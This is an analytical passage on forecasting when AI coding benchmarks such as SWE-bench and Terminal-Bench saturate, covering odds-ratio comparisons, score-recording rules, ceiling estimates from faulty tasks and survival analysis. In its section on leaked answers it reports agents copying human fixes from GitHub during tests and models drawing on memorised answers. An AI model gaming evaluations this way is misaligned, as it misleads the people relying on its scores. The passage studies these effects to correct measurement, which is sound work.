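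Lines of code and hours are imperfect measures of difficulty. A slow model can spend hours on something a person does quickly, and builders may set a long time limit only so that no model runs out of time. Long tasks can also be repetitive, and difficulty can rise without tasks getting longer. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on SWE-bench CLI, which tests changes across several files in open-source projects, with only 16.6%. The same model led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 64.8%.

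### Measuring a step by running the same model on both benchmarks

A more direct measure is the difference between one model's scores on the old benchmark and on its successor. Because the model is the same, this difference comes from the tasks, provided that the scaffold and budget are also similar.

The loss in percentage points is easy to read but depends on the model's starting score. A model at 95% is on the flat part of the S-curve, so it loses fewer points when the tasks get harder. Using odds corrects for much of this. The odds are the number of passes for each failure, p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so its odds are 0.808/0.192 = 4.21. It scores 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, so its odds there are 0.534/0.466 = 1.15. The harder benchmark divides its odds by 4.21/1.15, or about 3.7.

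| Step | Model | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark | Points lost | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified to Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 | 3.7 |
| Verified to Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 | 3.5 |
| Verified to Pro | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Verified to Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 | 10 |
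| Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 57.8 | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 61.4 | 19 |

The gap between SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro scores seems to shrink by almost half in percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5. As an odds ratio, the gap stays between 3.5 and 5.2 and is, if anything, larger for the strongest models. Part of that increase may come from faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which would lower the score of even a model that could solve all the others.

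The Terminal-Bench step is much larger, and the comparison is cleaner because the benchmark's maintainers ran both versions and published the results side by side. Even here the factor varies from 10 to 19, so no single number describes how much harder the new version is.

A benchmark builder can use these factors to guess the best model's first score on a successor. Suppose that model passes 90% of the old benchmark, which is odds of 9. A step of 4 would divide the odds to 2.25, or a score of 69%, and a step of 14 would divide them to 0.64, or 39%. A successor with a step like the one from Verified to Pro would therefore start fairly high on its S-curve if its builders waited until the old benchmark was nearly saturated.

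The method fails when the two benchmarks test different things. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and 70% on DeepSWE, so for that model the supposedly harder successor was easier. Opus 4.8 scored lower on DeepSWE, with 58% compared to 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro. The average of these two changes is close to zero, but that doesn't show that the benchmarks are equally difficult. The models have different strengths, the scaffolds differed, and SWE-Bench Pro's faulty tasks may have affected one model more than the other.

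The scaffold explains most of the drop in the earliest step, from HumanEval to SWE-bench Lite. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval, but on SWE-bench Lite it solved 2.7% with the early scaffold and 28.3% with the better one. Its odds of solving a problem therefore fell by a factor of about 73 with the early scaffold but only about 5 with the better one. These figures are rough because they mix different releases of GPT-4, but they suggest that the drop looked so steep partly because nobody had yet built good tools for working in repositories.

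### Terminal-Bench and its versions

Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks include configuring networks, analysing data and repairing security flaws. A team at Stanford University and the Laude Institute led its development. The first release, dated 19 May 2025 on the maintainers' news page, had 80 hand-made tasks, each with a human-checked solution. A few days later, Terminal-Bench (2025) reported a record of 43.2% for Claude Opus 4 and noted that this was the lowest score on the model's card. The coding tool Warp reached 52% by 25 June, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*.

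For version 2.0, in November 2025, the team dropped easier tasks and put together 89 harder ones. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* says the team aimed to keep leading models below 50%. Less than two weeks after the release, Google reported 54.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The conference paper *Terminal-Bench (2026)* still put the best scores below 65%, but Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* lists the record as 81.8% in March 2026 and 82.0% in April.

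Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports fixes to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. The fixes made the benchmark fairer but also brought it much closer to saturation. Afterward, every task had been solved by at least one agent.

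The Terminal-Bench maintainers asked for contributions to a harder version in March 2026 and released Terminal-Bench 3.0, with 74 tasks in seven domains, in July. They gave saturation as one reason, because many tasks no longer separated models and leaderboard entries had bunched together. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 differ by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0.

The new version spreads models' scores further apart, but with so few tasks the gain is smaller than it looks. If every task counts fully in Akhtar and colleagues' formula, the gap between the two models rises from 0.8 standard errors to 1.7, still below the usual threshold of 1.96. A paired test on the individual tasks might well show a significant difference between them.

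Version 4.0 followed a month later. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and added none. Of the eight, two were saturated, two were tasks that models refused to do, two had solutions that had become public, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The maintainers now treat a task as saturated when every model size in every family of the latest generation solves it in five out of five attempts. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit so that leading models rarely run out of time.

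Removing solved tasks lowers the scores of strong models, but the other changes raised them by more. Fable 5's 33.8% on version 3.0 amounts to about 25 of 74 tasks. If it had always solved two of the eight removed tasks and always failed the other six, removing them would have left it with 23 of 66, or 35%. It scored 44.5% on version 4.0, and the remaining ten points or so must come from longer time limits, repaired tasks and chance. Grok 4.5, by contrast, fell from 17.8% to 12.4%.

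With a benchmark maintained this way, a forecaster has to decide whether to predict the end of a single version or of the whole series. A version may last a few weeks, while the series could remain useful for years if the team keeps finding harder tasks. Scores across the series will not necessarily rise towards 100%, because the team removes tasks once all the latest models have mastered them. The first three gaps between releases were about six, six and two months, and the most recent was one month. These shrinking gaps are weak evidence of how fast models master new tasks, because the July release brought a new set of tasks but the August one was maintenance.

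Version 4.0 already has enough results for a short history of its own. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reproduces the leaderboard, which includes models older than the benchmark. Opus 4.8 (released 28 May) scored 23.6%, Fable 5 (9 June) 44.5%, Opus 5 (24 July) 53.9%, and Opus 5.5 (22 September) 64.8%, the best score as of October 2026. Scores rose 41 points across just under four months of releases, on a fixed set of tasks and with the same coding tool, Claude Code.

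### Rules for recording a score

The Terminal-Bench history is usable only because it dates each score by the model's release. If scores were dated by the day of the test, the models from May, June and July would all be dated August, and four months of progress would look like a few weeks. When a laboratory first gives a model to a small group, the record should include both the date of that limited release and the date of the general release.

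Model names can also cause dating errors. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded model under the same name in October. The upgraded model scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but CodingFleet, a tracker site, dates that score to June. This makes the rise to 62.3% in February 2025 appear to take eight months instead of four. The same site credits Fable 5 with the 93.9% that Mythos Preview had scored two months earlier.

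SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified need separate rows. When OpenAI introduced Verified, the screened set, it reported that GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified with the same scaffold. Joining the two histories in August 2024 would show the score doubling although the model had not changed.

Every entry should name the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% when Anthropic ran it with Codex, 75.1% in OpenAI's report with a specialised setup, and 81.8% with the agent ForgeCode. Recording only each model's highest score would mix progress in models with progress in scaffolds. For this reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent.

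Scaffolds can reverse a ranking. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% in the developers' own figures, but when CAIS tested both in its plain scaffold, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5%. Both comparisons are valid, but a forecaster should use one kind of score throughout and, where possible, repeat the forecast with the other.

The same note should include time limits and safeguards. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard limits and 92.1% with an early version of the 2.1 fixes and four hours per task. Listing the second score under version 2.0 would falsely show a model passing 90% on that version. On version 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, although they are the same underlying model. According to Agentpedia, Fable 5's safeguards passed work to another model in 20.9% of the trials.

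Excluded tasks usually matter less, but they can matter when a score is near a threshold. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's score of 74.9% means it solved about 357 of them. On the full set, it would have scored 71% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76% if it had passed them all. The likely error is much smaller than that. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs, and removing them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard by only 0.1 points. Still, the number of tasks is easy to record, and the excluded tasks could change how a question with a 75% threshold resolves.

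Recording version numbers prevents a larger error of the same kind. Opus 5 scored 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 53.9% on 4.0, so a chart labelled only "Terminal-Bench" would show 11 points of progress from an unchanged model. Terminal-Bench's new numbering makes this error easier to avoid. If the first number changes, the tasks or their environment have changed and everyone must run the models again. If the second changes, the old answers are still valid but need regrading. If only the third changes, existing scores stand. Scores belong in one series only if the first two numbers match.

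The unit of the score also needs its own column. At ProgramBench's release, no model had rebuilt any program well enough to pass every test, a score of 0%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 87.6% for Fable 5.1, but this is the average share of tests passed, on 166 of the 200 tasks and without the six-hour limit. Because these three numbers measure different things, a tracker that put them in one column would make the benchmark appear to go from unsolved to nearly solved in four months.

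## Estimating the real ceiling from faulty tasks, leaked answers and noise

The best model's score of 81% on SWE-Bench Pro could mean that it has about a fifth of the benchmark left to solve, or that it has already solved every solvable task. A forecaster has to decide which, because every curve fitted to past scores needs a level at which it flattens out. The obvious way to estimate this level is to audit the tasks, count those whose tests reject correct solutions, and subtract their share from 100%. OpenAI has done two such audits, but the best models have scored above the ceilings implied by both.

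### OpenAI's two audits

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a code detail that the issue never gave. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the issue didn't ask for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

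One of the faulty tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. In the issue, a user asks for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made this change added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If a model gets the diagrams right but calls its helper something else, Python stops with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

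The faulty 59.4% of the 138 tasks amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model can pass those 82 and every other task is sound, the highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The 362 tasks outside the 138 can be passed, since o3 solved them consistently, but OpenAI did not check whether their tests also accept wrong solutions.

In July 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents with access to each project's code then investigated the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Some of the faults are trivial. According to The Decoder,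 the instructions for one task specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

Subtracting the faulty tasks gives SWE-Bench Pro a ceiling of 66% by the engineers' count and 73% by the agents'. But both counts combine faults that make tasks harder to pass with tests that check too little, which make tasks easier to pass. Such tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the agents'. Without those tasks, the faulty shares fall to 24.7% and 23.3%, which removes most of the disagreement between the reviews and implies a ceiling of 75 to 77%. Claude Mythos 5 had already scored above that range in June, at 80.3%.

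### Guessing what the tests want

The excess is larger on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reports a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5, which means it fails 22 or 23 tasks. Even if all of those failures were among OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks, Mythos 5 would still have passed about 60 of the 82.

Models can pass some faulty tasks by luck or good judgement. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, including those that models usually pass. They asked two AI models whether the tests would reject some correct fix that a competent programmer might write from the instructions alone, and flagged a task only when both answered yes. On tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and past results, the method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks (23%) in Verified and 258 (35%)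 in Pro.

The top 30 systems on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks can still be solved because, for example, a model can pass a test that requires one exact error message by happening to write that message. A model that has learned a project's conventions will do so fairly often.

A better formula for the ceiling allows for this:

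C = s + g × f

Here s is the share of sound tasks, f is the share of faulty ones, and g is the chance that a capable model's correct fix passes a faulty task. Simply subtracting f from 1 sets g to zero. With OpenAI's count (f = 0.164) and g = 0.31, the ceiling for SWE-bench Verified is 0.836 + 0.31 × 0.164 = 0.887, or 89%. With Aggarwal and Hu's larger count (f = 0.234) and the same g, it is 84%.

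Neither figure reaches 95.5%, which would require g to be at least 0.73 with OpenAI's count and 0.81 with Aggarwal and Hu's. Mythos 5 may be much better than earlier systems at working out from the surrounding code what the maintainers wanted. That would be real programming ability, and the true ceiling would be well above 84%. The model may also have memorized the answers during training. To distinguish these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu suggest that future work ask models for the hidden details, first with only the issue and then with the repository as well, and compare models with different release dates.

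### Evidence of leaked answers

OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's answers, partly by having one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. In one Django task, the tests need a new parameter that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 drew on its memory of Django's release notes in its written reasoning. The same kind of check on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

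Laboratories acknowledge the problem in their own announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's note about memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro and a similar footnote from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also checked how much memorised tasks contributed to Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, but the check is only partly reassuring because both models may have been trained on the same answers.

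An agent can also look up an answer during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them, a loss of 114 tasks, or 15.6% of the benchmark. The paper also cites a separate repair project in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

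These losses are several times larger than the gap between Mythos 5's score on SWE-Bench Pro and the implied ceiling, so leaks could easily explain that gap. This isn't certain, because network access and the project history left in the test environment can differ between laboratories.

### Lenient tests and disagreement over faults

Tests that accept incomplete work raise scores even when no answers have leaked. In one SWE-Bench Pro task that Dan and colleagues describe, the model has to add a cache, but the tests cover only error handling, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. The problem is probably common in SWE-bench Verified too. Aggarwal and Hu cite an experiment in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of previously passing patches from the top 30 systems.

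People also disagree about what counts as a fault. SWE-bench Verified's tasks had all passed a human screening, and OpenAI's later reviewers still found 82 of them seriously faulty. On SWE-Bench Pro the counts range from 12% to 66%:

| What the auditors counted | Tasks | Share of 731 | Ceiling if no model could pass them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues: tasks discarded | 89 | 12% | 88% |
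| OpenAI: broken, according to agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% | 73% |
| OpenAI: broken, according to engineers | 249 | 34% | 66% |
| Aggarwal and Hu: tests demand unstated details | 258 | 35% | 65% |
| Dan and colleagues: tasks repaired or discarded | 480 | 66% | 34% |

The last row would put the ceiling at less than half the record score. Its figure is so high because Dan and colleagues counted every task-specific change, including 223 repairs that touched only the grading files, for example to stop a grader from running a project's whole test suite. The first row's figure is low because it leaves out the tasks they repaired, though it also includes some tasks with lenient tests, which were never impossible. A figure such as "30% of tasks are broken" is therefore of little use for estimating the ceiling unless the auditors also report how many of those tasks would reject a correct solution.

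### Repairing the tasks and testing again

A more direct way to measure how much faulty tasks lower scores is to repair them and see how far scores rise. Buchanan, Linderman and Re did this in *Benchmarks as Software* with the 28 tasks repaired for Terminal-Bench 2.1, 31% of the benchmark. Subtracting those tasks would have put version 2.0's ceiling at 69%, well below its record of 82%. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by at most 12 points. The agents' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so the faults had affected the agents' scores much more than their order.

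Aggarwal and Hu tried something similar on SWE-bench Verified without rerunning any of the systems. They had an AI model loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Counting these as solved would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 systems, or 7 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because loosened tests also let some wrong patches through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Even so, the upper limit is well below the 23 points implied by the number of flagged tasks.

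SWE-Bench Pro has been repaired the most thoroughly. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers reviewed the tasks that Dan and colleagues' AI-assisted audits had flagged. When they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution wrote a fix from the new text alone. They kept the correction only if that fix passed the hidden tests. The repaired benchmark, released in October 2026, has 642 tasks and blocks all network access except to the model. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%. Each task was solved by at least one leading model, so the benchmark's ceiling is now about 100%.

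Fable 5.1 had scored 81.2% on the original version. If it could solve 99.1% of the passable tasks there as well, the original ceiling was about 0.812/0.991 = 82%, and nearly all of the model's failures came from faulty tasks. This estimate is rough because the repaired instructions spell out requirements that a model previously had to guess, which may have made the tasks easier. If Fable 5.1 could solve only 95% of the passable tasks in the original, the ceiling would be 85%. Any leaked answers would have raised the 81.2% and made the estimated ceiling too high. The two runs may also have used different scaffolds and effort settings.

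### Computing resources and chance

The ceiling also depends on the machine. If a solution needs more memory than the test environment allows, the task is as impossible as one with a faulty test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting, where the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory.

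Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended level cut crashes and similar errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points because the model could install large software libraries and run tests that need a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0, choosing a level at which extra resources no longer affect the result.

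Time limits can matter even more, and a model that seems to have levelled off may just be running out of time. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model to a different scaffold cut its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

Scores also vary when nothing in the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of settings. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. They calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and that detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

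Their models solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks, so the results don't carry over directly to models near the ceiling, where scores have less room to vary by chance. If a model averages 95% on 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation between runs can't be much more than 1 point.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

These methods all estimate how high a score can go, but a score can stop measuring what people want to know long before it reaches that ceiling. For example, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR treats 68% as a full score. On that scale, the five models'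 scores averaged 24 points below their test scores.

The reasons went beyond style, as some patches broke other code and some did not fix the reported problem. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because few tasks in SWE-bench Verified are very short or very long, but the difference is large.

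The newest of these models came out in 2025, when the record on SWE-bench Verified was below 84% and scores were still rising. The benchmark was already misleading as a measure of the share of issues a model could fix to a project's standard.

It is less clear whether the gap grew over time. Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it is no real evidence of a trend. If the gap is constant, the benchmark can still track progress, even though it exaggerates how useful the models are.

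One of METR's results doesn't undermine the audits, although it seems to contradict them. Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would have accepted. The sample is small and wasn't random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are concentrated. Maintainers also turn down working code for other reasons. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a failed patch on a faulty task was correct.

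### A procedure for setting the ceiling

An audit should cover the failures and a random sample of the passes. Checking the failures finds tests that reject correct work. Checking the passes finds lenient tests and leaked answers, which an audit of failures will mostly miss. A sample of 100 passes gives only a rough estimate. If 10 turn out to be undeserved, the true share of undeserved passes could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

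Reviewers should have to prove each fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of a training set in which every verdict needs evidence beyond the auditors' judgement. To show that a test is too strict, for example, they must produce an alternative fix and run the test on it. Reviewers should also publish their labels for each task. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its conclusions but not these labels, and argues that leaderboards should show a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark. The second score would help forecasters because the ceiling on a subset of sound tasks is close to 100%.

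**The ceiling estimate should be a range.** The low end assumes that no model can pass the tasks with proven blocking faults. The high end assumes that models can pass some of them by guessing well, and should draw on scores from repaired tasks where they exist. For SWE-bench Verified, a reasonable range is 84% to about 96%, depending mainly on how much of Mythos 5's score came from memory. For SWE-Bench Pro, it is roughly 75% to 85%.

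Published scores may level off above the effective ceiling, because leaked answers and lenient tests raise scores beyond what valid work can earn. A curve for published scores should be fitted with the level where they stop rising, which can't be below the current record. The effective ceiling is useful for judging when further gains no longer show better programming.

It helps to state the smallest score gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, that gap is 4.2 points between two single runs (1.96 × 1.5 × √2) and 1.9 points between two five-run averages. If the two laboratories may have used different amounts of memory, adding 1.5 points is a sensible allowance on SWE-bench, which raises the thresholds to about 6 points for single runs and 3.4 for five-run averages. Anthropic similarly recommends scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless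 the setups are known to match.

The record on SWE-Bench Pro is 81.2%, and the real ceiling is at most 85%. Because the smallest meaningful gap is 3 to 4 points, there is room for at most one more measurable improvement.

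## Estimating from how long earlier benchmarks lasted

The simplest way to forecast how long a benchmark will stay useful is to look at how long similar benchmarks lasted. Forecasters call these past cases a reference class. If half of earlier coding benchmarks were saturated within 15 months, 15 months is a sensible first guess for a new one, even before any model has a score on it. The method needs only release dates and end dates, but benchmarks still in use have no end date yet.

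The easiest method is to count only benchmarks that have already saturated. The website Live in the Future does this for six benchmarks, from the image-recognition test ImageNet to SWE-bench Verified, and gives a median life of about two years. This method excludes the benchmarks that are lasting longest, because they have not saturated yet.

### Counting benchmarks that haven't ended

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. It centers on the survival function, S(t), the probability that a benchmark is still useful t months after its release. (S(t) is unrelated to the saturation index S.) The function starts at 1 and never rises. The median life is the first age at which S(t) is 0.5 or below.

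A benchmark that is still useful after four months is a censored observation, because we know only that its useful life is at least four months. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, also deals with censored observations. Its researchers stopped slow programs at a fixed time, so they knew only that those runs had not finished by then.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses both kinds of observation:

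S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ages tᵢ up to t

Here tᵢ is an age at which at least one benchmark ended, dᵢ is the number that ended at that age, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before that age. A censored benchmark counts towards nᵢ until our observation of it stops, then drops out without lowering S.

### Eight coding benchmarks

In this worked example, a benchmark ends when its frontier score first reaches 80%, and observation stops in October 2026. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0 are mostly repaired copies of 2.0 and 3.0, so each pair counts as one benchmark. SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified count separately.

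| Benchmark | Released | Months observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 | Jul 2026 | 3 | Still below 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Nov 2025 | 4 | Reached 80% |
| DeepSWE | Jun 2026 | 4 | Still below 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | 6 | Successor replaced it at 52% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Sep 2025 | 8 | Reached 80% |
| SWE-bench | Oct 2023 | 10 | Successor replaced it at 20% |
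| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 15 | Reached 80% |
| HumanEval | Jul 2021 | 32 | Reached 80% |

At four months, seven benchmarks are still under observation and one of them reaches 80%, so S falls to 6/7. DeepSWE then drops out because its record ends at four months, and Terminal-Bench 1.0 drops out at six months. Four benchmarks remain under observation at eight months, when SWE-Bench Pro reaches 80%.

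| Age in months | Under observation | Reached 80% | Multiply by | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median life is 15 months, and a new benchmark has a 64% chance of lasting more than a year. Without the four unfinished benchmarks, the lives are 4, 8, 15 and 32 months. S then falls by a quarter at each of those times and reaches 0.5 at eight months, so the median nearly halves and the chance of lasting more than a year drops to 50%.

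The median is a safer summary than the mean here. A forecaster could reasonably exclude HumanEval because it is not an agentic benchmark. Excluding it cuts the mean lifespan from 17.4 months to 11.2 but leaves the median at 15.

Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for the 64% estimate runs from about 15% to 90%. Even this is too narrow because it treats the benchmarks as independent, although a single strong model can saturate several at once.

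The result also depends on which scores count. Terminal-Bench 2.0 reached 81.8% with a specialised agent, but the evaluation company Vals AI ran the leading models in a plainer scaffold, and the top score on its archived leaderboard was 73.2% in June 2026. By Vals AI's scores, the benchmark had not saturated after seven months, which raises the estimated chance that a benchmark lasts more than a year from 64% to 75%.

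### Remaining life at a given age

If a benchmark has already lasted t months, the chance that it lasts another s months is S(t + s)/S(t), where S(t) is the probability that a benchmark lasts more than t months. Dividing by S(t) excludes benchmarks that ended earlier.

DeepSWE had lasted four months, and S at four months is 0.86. Its chance of lasting more than a year is therefore 0.64/0.86 = 75%, compared with 64% for a new benchmark. S falls to half of 0.86 at 15 months, so we estimate DeepSWE's median remaining life at 11 months.

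The same calculation gives a ten-month-old benchmark 5 more months, but it gives one that has just passed 15 months another 17. The estimate jumps because HumanEval is the only benchmark in the record that lasted longer than 15 months, not because benchmarks become that much more durable at that age. Past 15 months, the estimate is just how much longer HumanEval lasted. With this record, the method is of little use for benchmarks older than about ten months.

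The 11-month estimate for DeepSWE is probably too long, because it uses only the benchmark's age and ignores its opening score of 70%, ten points below the 80% end point. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark "already dead" if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends an opening score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, who suggests tasks so hard that a model three times better would still score zero.

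A forecaster could narrow the reference class to benchmarks with high opening scores. That class would fit the new benchmark better, but the forecast would rest on a single case in this record, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which started near 50% and took four months to reach 80%.

### Replacement as a competing end

Successors replaced two of the eight benchmarks before any model reached 80%. If we count those replacements as endings too, the median life falls to 10 months and the chance of lasting more than a year falls to 34%. These figures are right for estimating how long laboratories will keep reporting results, but misleading as estimates of saturation. For example, the best model still failed 80% of SWE-bench's tasks when SWE-bench Verified replaced it.

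Replacement and saturation are competing ends, since whichever comes first prevents us from observing the other. To estimate the chance of saturation when both are possible, we take each age at which a benchmark saturated, multiply the share that had met neither end by the fraction that saturated at that age, and add up the results. For the first year:

Saturated: 1 × 1/7 + 0.686 × 1/4 = 0.31

Replaced: 0.857 × 1/5 + 0.514 × 1/3 = 0.34

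The remaining 34% or so have neither saturated nor been replaced. A forecaster who counted every replacement as saturation would estimate a 66% chance of saturation within a year, more than double the correct 31%.

The earlier Kaplan-Meier estimate of this chance, which treats replacement as censoring, is 36%. It describes a hypothetical case in which nobody replaces benchmarks, and it assumes that the replaced ones would have lasted about as long as the others. This assumption is doubtful because maintainers watch the scores and may replace a benchmark when it is close to saturation. The call for contributions to Terminal-Bench 3.0 came in March 2026, the same month that the record on version 2.0 passed 80%.

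Statisticians call this informative censoring. *From Multi-site Kaplan-Meier Curves to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) gives a medical analogy, in which researchers stop observing a patient who starts a new treatment, and starting that treatment is related to the patient's outlook. The patients still under observation are then a poor guide to what would have happened to the patient who left.

The estimated median life of 15 months depends heavily on when the two benchmarks that laboratories stopped running would have reached 80%. The median would be 10 months if both had reached it immediately after their replacement, and 32 months if both had outlasted HumanEval.

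Published lists of retired benchmarks often mix saturation with other causes, such as the leaks, labelling errors and obsolete tasks that *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) gives as reasons for retirement. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) tests its health score on a "known-saturated" group that includes benchmarks dropped because of leaks or replaced by stronger successors. This matters little for recognising unhealthy benchmarks, but a forecaster who used such a group to estimate lifespans would assign saturation dates to benchmarks that never saturated.

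### What happened to 3,765 earlier benchmarks

The largest study of benchmark histories predates agentic coding. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, using results from Papers With Code, a website that collected scores from research papers.

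Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates. The researchers conclude that many benchmarks were never widely used, although gaps in the data exaggerate the problem. To measure the gaps, they checked 365 papers that cited a random sample of 20 datasets and found 14 that reported a new record. Scaled up, this implies about 291 record-setting papers for those datasets. The website had 95, about a third. Because the estimate relies on 14 papers, the true coverage could be from about 20% to 60%.

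For 654 benchmarks, the data included at least five successive records over at least a year. Some of these benchmarks had several metrics, which gave 1,079 histories in total. The researchers used a clustering program to sort the histories by shape:

| Shape of the history | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

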